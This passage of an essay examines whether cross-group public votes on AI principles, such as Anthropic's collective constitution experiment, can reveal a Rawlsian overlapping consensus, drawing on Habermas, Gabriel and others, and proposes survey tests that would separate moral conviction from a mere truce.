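Other uses of AI are closer to what Rawls had in mind. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel argues that norms of justice apply to AI in some settings. Developers there would have to be able to justify the system publicly, support citizens' rights and pay particular attention to its effects on the worst-off. An AI that helps a government decide who receives disability benefits plausibly needs to meet this standard, because claimants can't take their case to another government.

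General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because the same model may tell stories and advise an official. Switching to another model would also protect people less if most of them relied on a few models with similar principles. Organisers could apply the more demanding tests only to principles that affect rights, access to public services or political information, and accept an ordinary cross-group vote on the rest.

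### Whether acceptance makes a principle right

Philosophers have also disputed whether an overlapping consensus would do what Rawls wanted. Jürgen Habermas raised the best-known objection in a 1995 exchange with Rawls, asking whether the consensus helps to justify the principles of justice or only helps to keep society stable (Kędziora 2019, *Habermas and Rawls on an Epistemic Status of the Principles of Justice*).

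Either role for the overlapping consensus is awkward for Rawls. If it only brings stability, it has no bearing on whether his principles are right. If it helps to justify them, their validity depends partly on what Habermas called a "lucky convergence" of worldviews.

Rawls replied by distinguishing three kinds of justification:

- **Pro tanto justification** relies on political values alone. It shows that the conception can answer all or nearly all fundamental political questions, but other values might still outweigh it.
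- **Full justification** is a task for each citizen, who fits the conception into a wider religious or moral outlook.
- **Public justification** happens when reasonable citizens have all done this and take account of the fact that the others have too.

In Rawls's reply, which Besch quotes, citizens give weight only to the fact that the consensus exists, without examining each other's religions or philosophies. Agreement therefore provides some of the justification, but there must already be independent reasons for the political conception.

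Kędziora is not persuaded, because people who accept the same principles for different reasons may also understand them differently. A Catholic and a follower of Mill could both endorse Rawls's principles of justice but be unable to agree on what they imply about abortion. Kędziora also doubts that citizens could ever confirm that others had completed the full justification, since they see each other's doctrines only from the outside.

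Part of this objection seems too demanding. Rawls expected only a few questions of justice to have answers that everyone could accept, and he thought disputes about the exact limits of basic liberties would continue. People can disagree about abortion and still share a real consensus on free elections or religious liberty. The objection becomes serious if people interpret their shared principles differently in most of the cases that matter.

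Habermas's question is harder to answer for the organisers of a cross-group vote than for Rawls. Rawls argued for his principles without relying on a poll, by asking what people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. The organisers of Anthropic's experiment had no comparable argument for each statement, so the votes had to both select the principles and justify them. The main reason to consider the public's principles fair is that both groups accepted them.

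The order matters because critics had accused Rawls of making philosophy "political" in the wrong way. Rawls (1989) tried to answer this charge in *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus*. On Besch's reading, Rawls ruled out tailoring a political conception to the doctrines people happen to hold. A bridging criterion, by contrast, selects whatever the existing groups will accept.

The philosopher Richard Rorty read the later Rawls as describing "the way we live now". If that reading were correct, a good survey of shared opinions would come close to what Rawls wanted. Forst rejects it in *Political Liberalism: A Kantian View*. Rawls insisted that people affirm the principles on moral grounds, which supports Forst, because a survey could describe a truce as accurately as a moral agreement.

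### The case for using votes as evidence

A cross-group vote can still help people find an overlapping consensus. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, applies Rawls's idea to AI. He argues that people can keep their different values because they need to agree only on principles for AI, and they can endorse those principles for different religious or philosophical reasons.

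Choosing AI principles looks more manageable if people don't have to share deeper beliefs. A Catholic and an atheist who will never agree about God may agree that an AI should not deceive its users. But Gabriel is interested in what free and equal people might reasonably agree on, while a vote records what a particular sample accepted on a particular day. He also suggests that advanced AI could show people what a world governed by different principles would look like. That would help voters judge what they could live with.

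Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, criticise two simpler goals for AI: following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that both goals leave too much undecided for systems that affect many parties in many settings, and that neither gives enough weight to the need to justify how an AI system operates. Their alternative is the fair treatment of the claims, or demands, that different people can make of a system. *Positive Alignment* (2026) summarises their view as saying that principles should come from procedures that include the people affected, so that the principles suit the context and prioritise fair outcomes.

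Because the public wrote the constitution, people have a reason to accept it that they don't have for a company's own list. But it still leaves open some of the same questions that Gabriel and Keeling find unanswered in the simpler goals. Its procedure also fell short of their standard, because participants never had to justify their votes to anyone. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, favour impartial deliberation as a way to identify principles.

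*Justice After Identity* (2026) treats human preferences as evidence about how an AI should behave but not as the final standard. That seems the right way to treat cross-group votes too. They are better at ruling out an overlapping consensus than at confirming one. Suppose a statement is equally likely to have moral agreement behind it or only a truce, and that moral agreements pass a cross-group vote 95% of the time and truces 70% of the time. A pass raises the probability of moral agreement only from 50% to about 58%, while a failure lowers it to about 14%. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever truces pass nearly as often as moral agreements do.

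Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, are more pessimistic. They argue that crowdsourcing, human feedback and constitutional AI do not give people enough reason to believe a model's morally controversial outputs, or give the model the political legitimacy to produce them. This is a strong objection to letting a model recommend or condemn assisted dying because of a vote on general principles. It is much weaker against a principle such as making clear that a response comes from an AI, which few people of any outlook would oppose.

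### Tests that would separate conviction from a truce

#### Ask people for their reasons

Organisers could ask voters to explain some of their choices, then have readers from different groups sort the explanations by whether they give a moral reason or suggest a truce, without knowing who wrote them. For example, "People should be free to choose their faith" is a moral reason, while "Otherwise the other side will control it" suggests a truce.

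OpenAI's 2025 survey collected participants' reasons, but the company did not use them to test whether opposing groups had moral reasons for agreeing. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) aims to ground AI principles in people's reasons and values.

Stated reasons are limited evidence because people often give respectable reasons for self-interested choices and may not know which of their beliefs others could share. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) argues that people can't tell from within their own culture whether a moral answer rests on principles that other cultures might accept.

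Changing the details of a statement would help to check the explanations. *Justice After Identity* recommends reasons that still hold when framing and identity change. Organisers could ask some voters whether an AI should refuse to mock Christians, and others whether it should refuse to mock Muslims. If Christians and Muslims each supported only the rule protecting their own group, they would not share a principle of respect for religion.

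#### Ask what they would do with power

Rawls's own test is easy to turn into a survey question: "If people who share your views could choose the AI's principles alone, would you keep this one?" Invented answers show what it could add:

| The AI should… | Agree now, in each group | Group A would keep it | Group B would keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| protect users' privacy | 90% | 88% | 86% |
| stay neutral between political parties | 90% | 85% | 45% |

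Polis would score each statement at about 0.81. Answers to the follow-up question suggest that half of group B's supporters accept political neutrality only because they can't have an AI that favours their party.

People may exaggerate how fair they would be with power, though. A more convincing test would let a panel from each group edit its own copy of the list, and a developer would then train a separate test model on each copy. Principles that both panels kept would have stronger support than a survey could show.

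However, people may refuse to keep a principle because they distrust others. Enríquez and colleagues describe research by Braley and colleagues on people who value democratic norms but fear that their opponents will exploit them. That fear gives them an incentive to abandon the norms first, and correcting their mistaken beliefs about their opponents increases their support for the norms. These findings fit Rawls's assumption that people will do their part in a fair arrangement if they are reasonably sure that others will too.

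Organisers could therefore ask the question again after telling voters how many people in the other group would keep the principle. If support rose from 45% to 70%, distrust would explain much of the initial refusal, whereas a truce would be the more likely explanation if support stayed at 45%.

#### Repeat the vote after discussion and over time

Rawls was interested in convictions that people still hold after reflection, but quick votes on short statements give them little chance to reflect. Enríquez and colleagues cite studies in which people who deliberated changed their views in response to evidence and recognised concerns they had not considered. Agreement may therefore grow or shrink once people hear objections.

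The vTaiwan workshop and the 2023 Remesh dialogues tested part of this. A stronger study would randomly assign half the participants to discuss the principles, then ask everyone to vote again, which would separate the effect of discussion from the effect of seeing the statements twice.

Asking the same people again a year later would also help, especially after an election, which can change which side holds power. If Democrats and Republicans both support political neutrality in an AI before a presidential election, organisers could check whether the winners still support it afterwards. Repeating the survey after one election can't establish that an agreement will last for generations, but it could reveal whether the agreement depends on who is in office.

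#### Test how people apply the principles

Following Rawls's point about evidence, organisers could ask people how they would settle a disagreement, as well as comparing the responses each group chooses. For a principle about accurate medical information, voters could say whether they would rely on official health agencies, published research or their own doctor. If the groups trusted entirely different sources, the principle would settle few disputes about vaccines.

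Organisers could also change the wording of the original vote. Rawls said that citizens should ideally think of themselves as legislators and ask which laws they could support with reasons that others might reasonably accept. Most people probably read "Do you agree?" as a question about their own preferences. Organisers could ask half the voters "Do you agree?" and the other half "Could you justify this rule to someone who doesn't share your religion or politics?" A statement that passed only under the first wording would be popular in both groups, but for reasons that its supporters doubted the other side could accept.
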